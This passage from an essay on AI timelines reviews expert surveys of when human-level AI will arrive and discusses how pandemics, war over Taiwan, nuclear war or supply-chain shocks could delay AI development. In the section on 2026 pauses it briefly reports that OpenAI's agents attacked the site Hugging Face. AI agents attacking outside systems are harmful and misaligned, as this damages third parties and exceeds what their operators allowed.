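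Respondents could answer "never" instead of giving a year. Two people (1.2%) did so for a 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 2075 figure for a 90% chance covers only respondents who gave a year. Counting the 28 "never" answers as very late dates would make that figure later.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. In a question about research methods, 17.8% of respondents (about thirty people) chose the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Anyone who believed this should have answered "never" to all three parts of the question on dates, but only two people did so for a 10% chance. The rest either skipped the question on dates or gave one of the two questions little thought. On the methods question, the groups also disagreed about brain emulation, on which Chalmers rested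 most of his case for human-level AI. It was rated among the most promising approaches by 46% of the AGI conference participants and none of the most cited researchers.

Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that HLMI existed and to estimate the chance that a machine would greatly surpass "every human in most professions" within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The thirty-year question is close to Chalmers's third premise, that superintelligence would follow superhuman AI within decades, and answers to it ranged from 90% among the AGI participants to 50% among the most cited researchers.

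The question about superintelligence did not repeat the assumption that science continues undisturbed, so strictly speaking, respondents should have lowered their answers to allow for a war or a pandemic during those thirty years. Few probably did, because they had just been told to ignore such events.

### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts uses the term HLMI for a much more demanding milestone than Müller and Bostrom, who required machines to do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI exists when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what is feasible rather than what businesses have adopted. A machine that met this definition would be at least close to superhuman AI, though "human workers"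 need not mean the best ones.

The surveys also include a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | Year with a 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
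| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 result as 2059 and later corrected it slightly.)

The latest figure of 2042 is almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but the later respondents were dating something far more difficult. Expert opinion has therefore moved in the intervening decade and more, even though the dates are similar.

The AI Impacts dates come from an average of respondents' probability curves, not from the median of the years they named. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. If one person thinks there is a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047 and another thinks there is a 10% chance, the average is 50%, although neither of them believes it. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How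 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices that someone else could reasonably make differently.

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the 50% year moved thirteen years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, and respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. However, Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion.

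Respondents changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The two surveys had 32 tasks in common, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. Some difference makes sense, because a task that people already expect within ten years has little room to move. But a thirteen-year shift for HLMI and a one-year shift for tasks suggest that many researchers revised their general impression of how fast AI was progressing without revising their view of what it would soon be able to do. In 2023 they also expected HLMI in 24 years, but expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. This order is odd because HLMI would do every task better than people, though people seldom solve such problems either.

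AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the date of 2042 without any condition, but AI Impacts uses almost identical questions every year, so this date very probably also assumes that science continues undisturbed. Most respondents answered before they had seen the coding agents that began to write much of the AI companies' software in 2025.

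### Every task or every occupation

The two sets of dates in the last table are inconsistent. In every survey, researchers have put full automation of labor more than half a century later than HLMI, but HLMI should arrive no earlier than full automation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one very complicated task, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. According to a recollection in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a discussion of the surveys on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace, who leads them, meant "task" to be general enough to include any occupation. AI Impacts assigns people to one question or the other at random, so a difference between the two groups can't explain the gap.

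Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that people might think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or might consider what employers would let machines do rather than what machines could do. The automation question also comes after several questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about specific jobs first may make people more cautious.

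Another of their suggestions concerns the exception for catastrophe. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. If researchers expect a disruption, they would presumably give later dates on questions that don't tell them to ignore it.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap fear of disruption could explain. In 2023, researchers put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests perhaps 30% by 2037. They put the chance of full automation by 2037 at 10%. If the two milestones are the same and fear of disruption accounts for the whole difference, researchers must have put the chance of science reaching 2037 undisturbed at 10% divided by 30%, or about one in three. It is hard to believe that they were so pessimistic on average. Fear of disruption may account for some of the gap, but most of it must come from how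 people understood the questions.

A fair summary would use both sets of answers, but AI Impacts has not usually done this. In its *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Grace conceded that the headline date "biasedly" left out the automation data. Adamczewski combined the two sets for 2023 and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against quoting a single median year, which hides how wide that range is.

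A smaller change in wording also matters. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the milestone was within each. Both are ways to ask for the same belief, but the first group gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth.

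This difference of 17 years is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings both times, and even the later of the two 2023 figures was earlier than the combined figure from 2022. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence for any particular year than for the claim that researchers have come to expect HLMI sooner.

### Who answers

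Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of AI discussed earlier, spoke at one of the conferences from which Müller and Bostrom drew their respondents. He refused to take part in the survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics also refused, the remaining answers would skew early. To test this, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to do so, and three did. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's median, and the third expected it later than the philosophy conference's median. These three answers don't support the suspicion that the results skew early, but they are too few to settle the question.

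AI Impacts has put more work into the problem. Its researchers pay respondents and send an invitation that mentions only "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people they contacted completed the 2023 survey, and about 10% responded to the next one. A commenter on Grace's forum summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. The commenter was concerned about answers on risk, but people who think advanced AI is a fantasy might well skip the survey for the same reason. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that only around 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get responses from about 10%.

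Some of the known biases make the dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, and they were less likely to respond. The latest sample probably also includes few staff from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications and these companies publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased systems first, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on the technology, so adding more of them would not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

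All of these effects seem small compared with the difference between "task" and "occupation". Even a perfectly representative sample wouldn't show whether AI researchers are good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and AI Impacts advises treating the dates as rough estimates.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from spring 2026. The institute defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

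These dates are also conditional, but they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption works out to roughly a 40% chance overall. The AI Impacts condition excludes disasters, whereas this one excludes every future in which AGI comes later than 2100 or never, for whatever reason. A panellist who thinks that AGI is three centuries away therefore can't move the date past 2100. Because the two groups answered different questions, their dates of 2050 and 2042 aren't directly comparable.

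The institute also has to decide in advance who will judge whether AGI exists, and for some questions it asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will later say. These predictions are easy to misread as the probability of the event itself. The institute corrected its description of one result after a forum writer called titotal pointed out this error, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

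Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. The research organisation METR measures the longest software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. The figure was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The median expert expected the figure to reach 8 hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

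The experts' two answers imply a sudden slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, systems would reach 8 hours before the end of 2027. If they don't reach it until 2030, the next doubling takes between two and three years. The previous section gave some reasons to expect a slowdown, but it is strange for one to begin just after the year in which the experts answered. The superforecasters' answers are more consistent with each other, though they also imply a slowdown.

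AI researchers in general may expect AGI sooner than the panel does. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them online in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. Just over 22% said that AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and only 4% thought it impossible. More than half thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll's definition of AGI was easier to meet than the institute's, since a system had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, not beat the best professionals in every field. With 103 people in the sample, none of these percentages is precise.

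### How earlier forecasts have done

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and was wrong. A fair record also has to include less confident forecasters, whose predictions appear in several old polls.

In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, who were asked how long it would be before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level". Nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. These add up to 62%, and Müller and Bostrom, who reprint the figures, don't account for the rest. The people who chose ten or twenty years were clearly wrong. Those who chose fifty were predicting the early 2020s, when ChatGPT appeared. Their prediction was still too early by most standards, but not absurd.

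At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants answered a similar question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The 5% who expected this within ten years were wrong. Another 41% said it would take more than fifty years, and 41% said it would never happen. The Cybernews poll used a different definition and surveyed different people, so the fall from 41% to 4% doesn't measure a trend, but it very likely reflects some real change of opinion.

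Three years after the Dartmouth poll, Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 participants at an AGI conference. The participants gave AI an even chance of passing a school examination for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Chatbots already pass examinations meant for university students, so AI reached the first milestone years earlier than forecast, even though the forecasters were enthusiasts.

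Only some of these forecasts fit the pattern people often cite to dismiss them all, that human-level AI is always about 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom repeat the observation and cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the poor record of AI predictions. Their own result fits the pattern closely, since 2040 was 27 or 28 years away when they asked. Vinge's thirty years fits fairly well, but the Dartmouth participants' forecast and the AI Impacts series don't fit at all. The AI Impacts date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, whereas a date that stayed 25 years away would have moved from 2041 to 2049.

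The forecast date moved closer in three successive surveys. If forecasters take account of everything they know, new information should move their forecasts later about as often as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier respondents underestimated progress. Three revisions are not many, however, and the two larger ones came during the same burst of enthusiasm about chatbots, which could fade.

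Müller and Bostrom also asked experts in 2012 and 2013 which approaches were likely to contribute most. Cognitive science came first, listed by 48% of respondents, while only 40% listed neural networks and 36% listed large datasets. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. Most of these experts did not foresee where the next decade's progress would come from, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts of its timing.

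The task forecasts from 2023 are just starting to come due. Researchers surveyed that year gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and could download a language model and train it further without help. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026, so both very probably became feasible early, though only by a year or two. The longer-range forecasts are more informative. Respondents expected to wait 12 years for AI that could replicate a high-quality machine learning paper and 19 years for AI that could research and write one. Both figures look too long, given how much of their own research AI companies now hand to AI.

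Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted the events of 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters can agree closely about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how well those scores predict AI's ability to do other human work.

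## How a catastrophe could interrupt AI development

The survey organisers told AI researchers to ignore any major disruption of science but left them to decide what would count as one. Chalmers is more precise. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as "defeaters" that could keep people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. He derives these from the assumption that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A disaster or a shortage of resources makes circumstances unfavourable, while disinclination and active prevention concern what people want. Any of these could occur before human-level AI exists or between then and superintelligence.

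In a critical piece carried by IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That reading would make Chalmers's conclusion trivial, but Chalmers defines defeaters more narrowly. If intelligence turned out to have a ceiling just above the human level, the ceiling wouldn't count as a defeater, and his argument would be wrong. A war would count, because it would interrupt people who could otherwise have built the machine.

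He admits that the line between unfavorable circumstances and a lack of capacity is blurry for resources. If superhuman AI needed more electricity than people could ever generate, either could be called the obstacle.

### The hard cases

The definition doesn't specify how long the obstacle has to last. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI, so a ten-year delay wouldn't undermine his conclusion. The same delay would make a forecast of AI by 2035 wrong, and most survey respondents would surely call its cause a major negative disruption. So an event can fall under the surveys' exception without defeating Chalmers's argument, and the reverse is also possible.

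| Event | Major negative disruption of science? | Would it defeat Chalmers's argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Of some sciences, yes; of AI research, no | No |
| AI companies' short pauses in 2026 | No | No |
| A long depression | Unclear; it depends on the depth | Only if it lasted for generations |
| An invasion of Taiwan | Very probably | Not if the delay is about ten years |
| A treaty that halts AI training | Unclear, since other science continues | Yes, if it holds for centuries |
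| A full-scale nuclear war | Yes | It depends on whether the survivors recover |

Covid-19 closed universities and borders, but AI research hardly slowed. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model, in May 2020, and DeepMind announced its breakthrough in predicting protein structures that November. Researchers submitted about 9,500 papers to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, up from about 6,700 the year before. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $412 billion in 2019 to $440 billion in 2020 and $556 billion in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Submissions and sales might both have risen faster without the pandemic, and sales in dollars partly reflect prices. AI work is unusually easy to do from home, and people stuck at home bought a lot of computers. The chip shortage hit as economies reopened, and it hurt carmakers far more than AI laboratories.

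Covid is weak evidence about a worse disease, however. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that the 1918 influenza killed about 1% of humanity, roughly ten times the share that Covid had killed by 2023. A pandemic would have to kill about 10% of humanity, ten times the influenza's share, to meet the definition of a global catastrophe.

The Great Depression is a better test of what a long slump does to research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that applications for American invention patents fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. They also note that people kept inventing throughout the 1930s, and a firm short of cash may stop paying patent lawyers. AI development is probably more exposed than research was then, because it relies on investors willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars before they see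 a return. Chalmers lists a lack of resources among the possible defeaters but expects money and energy to be sufficient.

A treaty is harder to classify, since its supporters would not call it a disaster and physicists and biologists could continue their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would monitor the production of AI chips, starting with memory, processors and the machines that print them. The paper considers this feasible because so few companies make these things, although China is building its own supply chain. Chalmers doubts that anyone could keep up active prevention indefinitely.

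The pauses of 2026 were much smaller. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the computing power used for training doubles every six months, two weeks is about a thirteenth of the doubling time. In September, the company paused more of its work and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. An open-ended pause could seriously interrupt AI development, but only if competitors stopped too.

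### One supplier, one island

AI developers need chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration using the index that competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index adds up the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

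The companies that provide AI models score only about 1,150. The steps needed to make an AI chip score much higher:

- A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, which gives this step the maximum score of 10,000.
- Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, for a score of 8,100.
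- Three companies make all of the high-bandwidth memory, for a score of 4,174.
- China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in electronics, for a score of 9,804.

These scores matter after a disaster because losing even a cheap input can halt production. If a material accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price makes the chip only 0.9% more expensive, but without the material the chip can't be made at all. As Akimitsu argues, the danger comes from losing the supply of such an input, not from paying more for it.

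Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking vary widely, mostly because "advanced" has no fixed meaning. Evertiq, a trade news site, puts Taiwan's share of capacity in 2023 at 68% under a broad definition and nearly 80% for the newer, EUV-generation processes. For the most advanced chips, Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share at over 90%, though some of TSMC's plants are outside Taiwan. The often-repeated figure of 92% for Taiwan dates from 2019. Whichever figure is right, the number of plants involved is small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than twenty fabrication plants that are necessary for AI chips.

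### The Hormuz test

In 2026, a war thousands of kilometres from the factories threatened part of this supply chain. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian retaliation damaged Qatar's gas plants and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan had been getting about 86% of its helium from Qatar, along with the gas for roughly 16% of its electricity. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for finding leaks, and they have no large-scale substitute.

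The chip factories kept running. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) found in April that suppliers had redirected gas cargoes to Taiwan, including some meant for Japan and South Korea, and that chipmakers had bought helium from North America. TSMC had expanded its recycling after an earlier shortage and can now recover up to 80 or 90% of the helium it uses. The price of helium nearly doubled in some cases, which hurt smaller manufacturers of cheap chips, some of whom cannot recycle helium, but TSMC reported no significant impact.

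A longer shortage would probably have affected AI chips last. Chipmakers short of helium would prioritize their most profitable products, according to an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*, and AI chips are among the most profitable. So the supply chain is more resilient than its reliance on single suppliers suggests, at least when only one input is disrupted and other countries are willing to help. A blockade of Taiwan would also stop replacement cargoes, and the island's reserve of liquefied gas would last eleven days.

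### A war over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion could shut down Taiwan's chip plants even if China didn't target them. In its invasion scenario, Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects missiles aimed at military targets to hit some nearby factories. Cyberattacks and cut cables could deprive the rest of power and water, and engineers might not come to work under bombardment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add sabotage, which they think almost any party might attempt: the Taiwanese government, TSMC's own staff, the Americans, or the Chinese if they were about to lose the island after taking it. Foreign suppliers could also disable the machines' software remotely. Even a peaceful takeover might not keep production going, since new owners who didn't know the processes would struggle to make enough working chips.

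A war that cut off Taiwan's chip production would reduce the world's supply of cutting-edge processors by 62%, based on 2024 capacity. Once export bans and shipping losses are included, Bloomberg Economics estimates that production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75%. World output would drop by 9.6% in the first year, more than in the financial crisis or the Covid pandemic. These estimates assume that the fighting stays in Asia and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out much of the effect that a crash in AI shares might have on investment, so the damage to AI companies could be worse than the general figures imply.

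AI companies would have little to fall back on. Semafor's *The Strait of Hormuz closure is a crisis — and a wake-up call* cites a 2022 study which found that American technology firms had only a few months' supply of chips, and argues that they have barely prepared since. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas plants could take over some of the work, but they have no idle capacity, and engineers need years to adapt a chip design to a different factory. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, thinks the United States would probably need decades to match Taiwan's whole cluster of suppliers and skilled workers. Amodei's estimate of ten years lies between these, and is a reasonable guess if AI companies need several good factories but not the whole cluster.

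If a war froze the supply of computing power, AI development would slow down rather than stop, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that allow a rough calculation of the slowdown. Developers have been increasing the computing power used for training by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and better algorithms have been worth about another factor of 3, which makes a combined factor of 13.5. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate without any growth in computing power, only the factor of 3 would remain, or about two fifths of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

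The damage would also be uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI and might give China the lead. China would suffer too, as Bloomberg Economics expects its manufacturers to be short of 30% of their chips. Of the 164 leading models Akimitsu counts for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. A disaster that crippled only one of the two countries would leave the developers of about half of these models at work.

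### Nuclear war destroys the equipment

A nuclear war could destroy several parts of the AI supply chain within hours. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, near the Pentagon, and ASML assembles its chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, a NATO member. A war between the United States and either Russia or China would put at least some of these places at risk, even if the attacker wasn't targeting AI.

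Electricity might fail over a much larger area than the bombs destroyed. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends surges through power lines and connected equipment. During an American test over the Pacific in 1962, street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Engineers disagree about how much permanent damage a pulse would do to a modern grid or to servers in a well-shielded building.

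Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and forecasters expect that share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. After an attack, hospitals and water pumps would have a better claim to the remaining power. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in peacetime, and a new American power station typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. An emergency government could waive most of the paperwork, but construction would still require transformers and copper.

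The most serious effect of a nuclear war might be hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, mostly in countries that no missile had hit. The estimate depends heavily on how much soot rises that high, and some modellers expect much less soot. If it is even roughly right, countries with intact laboratories would still need their engineers and electricity to grow food. A war between India and Pakistan could also interrupt AI development if it caused such a famine, even though it would destroy no important chip factory.

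### A pandemic removes people

A severe pandemic would leave factories and data centres standing, but might not leave enough people who know how to run them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list the ways a pandemic could delay AI: deaths among important researchers, staff shortages, closed borders, and a recession that stops companies from building new factories.

Deaths alone would stop AI research only if they were extremely numerous. For its latest survey, AI Impacts found nearly 20,000 researchers to contact, counting only those who had published at the leading venues. If a pandemic killed a tenth of them at random, about 18,000 would be left, and the field has often grown by more than a tenth in a year. The losses would matter more in a chip factory, where a process may depend on a few people who have spent years learning why a particular machine malfunctions. Similarly, only ASML's staff have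 experience building its machines, because no other company supplies them.

In a pandemic, fear of infection could do more damage than the deaths themselves. A disease that killed a tenth of the population might keep half of it at home, including the people who run power stations and drive food lorries. Programmers could work from home in 2020 because other people kept going out to work. If those people stopped, the effects would start to resemble those of a nuclear war, with data centres losing power and engineers running short of food. But people could switch the data centres back on once the disease had passed, if the equipment had survived the neglect.

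### What would be left

Knowledge would probably survive almost anything short of extinction. Universities and private computers worldwide hold copies of the published research. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a snapshot of public source code on film in a disused Arctic coal mine, though it predates most of the code behind today's AI.

A trained model is also just a file of numbers that a developer can copy. Chinese companies publish many of theirs as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. According to Akimitsu, these handled about 66% of the activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models. Copies therefore exist in many places. But the owners of the most capable American models keep them secret, presumably in a limited number of well-guarded data centres, and could lose them altogether.

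Written records don't contain everything that AI researchers and chip engineers know. Research papers usually leave out failed experiments, and no manual contains everything that TSMC's engineers know about getting good chips out of a new process. Survivors of a catastrophe could read how such chips work and still be unable to make one.

Survivors who couldn't make new AI chips could use the existing ones for a while. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the life of an AI chip at typically only a few years. This is partly because companies replace working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity. Without newer ones, they would keep the old ones running. If, for illustration, a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years and about an eighth after twenty, though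 spare parts and cooling might run out sooner. Survivors who restored power within a few years could therefore continue training models on the old hardware, but those who took fifty years would have to make new chips.

### Why a war can also speed things up

The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and also produced some of the first electronic computers. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, engineers had the first Colossus working by early 1944, less than a year after they began building it, and had ten by the end of the war. The American army ordered ENIAC, a much more flexible machine, in 1943 to calculate artillery tables, and paid nearly half a million dollars for it. American federal spending on research and development rose from under $100 million in 1940 to well over $1 billion in 1945.

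The engineer Konrad Zuse had completed a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, before either of these. The German government refused to pay for an electronic successor, and an Allied air raid destroyed the original in 1943.

The war gave these machines a customer who needed results quickly, didn't expect a profit and could order scientists to work together, but it did not create the ideas behind them. It helped only where a government thought the machine would be useful before the fighting ended and where bombs didn't reach the workshop. ENIAC was in Philadelphia, well out of the bombers' reach. Secrecy also reduced the benefit. The British government broke up most of the Colossus machines after the war and kept them secret until the 1970s, so later designers could learn little from them.

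AI today would meet the first condition much more easily than computers did in 1940, because armed forces already use it. Ely Ratner, a defence adviser in the Biden administration, told Semafor that the war in Iran had revealed a revolution in military affairs, especially in the use of AI for fighting. A government at war would have good reason to give its AI laboratories money, electricity and whatever chips it could get. A long conventional war that left the factories intact could make superhuman AI arrive sooner.

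But AI's military value also makes the laboratories and their suppliers worth attacking. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a country whose rival was close to human-level AI might strike first, with missiles, cyberattacks or economic measures, and that this could easily delay the technology by years. In the 1940s the United States could build computers out of its enemies' reach, but today's missiles can reach Virginia, and much of the chip production that American laboratories depend on is within 200 kilometres of the Chinese coast.

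## Whether AI development would resume after a catastrophe

If missiles hit both Virginia and Taiwan, AI development could go one of four ways. Industrial society might survive elsewhere and resume the work after a delay of years, as Dario Amodei expects after an invasion of Taiwan. It might collapse over most of the world, leaving the survivors' descendants to rebuild it and return to AI research, possibly centuries later. People might survive but never get back to developing advanced AI. Finally, everyone might die.

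All four would make a forecast wrong if it gave a near date, such as 2042. But only a permanent halt or extinction would keep AI from ever surpassing humans. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would prevent this forever therefore has to explain why it would lead to one of those two.

### Bostrom's four futures and Vinge's wheel

Bostrom sorts humanity's long-term futures into four families in the essay that contains his technological completion conjecture. In *extinction*, humans die out. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation keeps falling and recovering for ever. In *plateau*, technology permanently levels off near its present state or somewhat above it. In *posthumanity*, technology radically changes the human condition, through superintelligent machines, much longer lives or something else.

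After a recovery, all four outcomes are possible again. A permanent halt resembles the plateau, though it could be at a far lower level than Bostrom had in mind. He would class such a halt, like extinction, as an existential disaster, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. He finds an endless cycle of collapse and recovery nearly as hard to explain, because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, even those that saw it coming, without ever being strong enough to kill everyone.

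Vinge explored similar ground in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation. He asked his audience to imagine that programmers never learn to exploit better hardware. Enormous software projects fail, chipmakers lose their reason to improve their products, and by 2040 elderly nerds are wandering around asking what happened to the Singularity. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams and described three futures that could come after it:

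- *A Return to MADness*, named after mutually assured destruction, in which countries go back to nuclear confrontation. One "bad afternoon" returns humanity to the Stone Age, and in the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk the survivors gradually dwindle to extinction.
- *The Golden Age*, in which the population shrinks peacefully to about three billion and people live well for thousands of years.
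- *The Wheel of Time*, in which disasters and recoveries of various sizes follow one another.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, but admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst could probably kill everyone. In this scenario, disasters and recoveries can repeat for tens of thousands of years without producing superhuman machines because Vinge assumed at the outset that nobody could write the software. The scenario is therefore not evidence that disasters prevent AI. If somebody can write the software, each recovery is another chance to do it.

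### Delay or collapse?

In the argument that a catastrophe would only delay AI, enough people survive, and they keep or relearn what they need to know. They find the materials and energy to rebuild industry. Countries and companies compete again, which gives them reasons to build AI, and researchers can start from the work their predecessors left behind.

Very few people have studied any of this. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, points out that no university has a department of "Disaster Apocalypse Studies". The most detailed work is two essays by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, one on whether a collapse would lead to extinction and the other on whether it would lead to lasting stagnation. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch, helped supervise both. The philosopher William MacAskill, author of *What We Owe the Future*, gave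 her guidance, and the second essay draws on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. Because of these connections, agreement among these writers would not amount to several independent opinions.

Dartnell and Rodriguez disagree about how easily civilisation would collapse. Dartnell thinks collapse is likely even if a catastrophe kills half of humanity or less. Rodriguez doubts it, provided that the catastrophe doesn't damage buildings or the climate, because four billion people would remain and some regions would suffer less than others. Most of the experts she interviewed also thought it very unlikely that food, water and power systems would fail everywhere at once. If even one large industrial region keeps these systems running, AI development is only delayed. Most past disasters have also only delayed the progress of humanity as a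 whole. Bostrom notes that every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on.

The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, gives the best reason to side with Dartnell. He compares social collapse to slipping on a staircase, where the main danger is that one slip leads to another until you have fallen dozens of steps. Modern production needs electricity, water, transport, medicine and much else at the same time, and the long failure of any one can bring down the rest. Regions also specialise, so losing one can cripple places that no bomb has hit. A world that relies on single suppliers for its AI chips is more exposed to these cascading failures than the world of 1940 was.

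### How few people are enough

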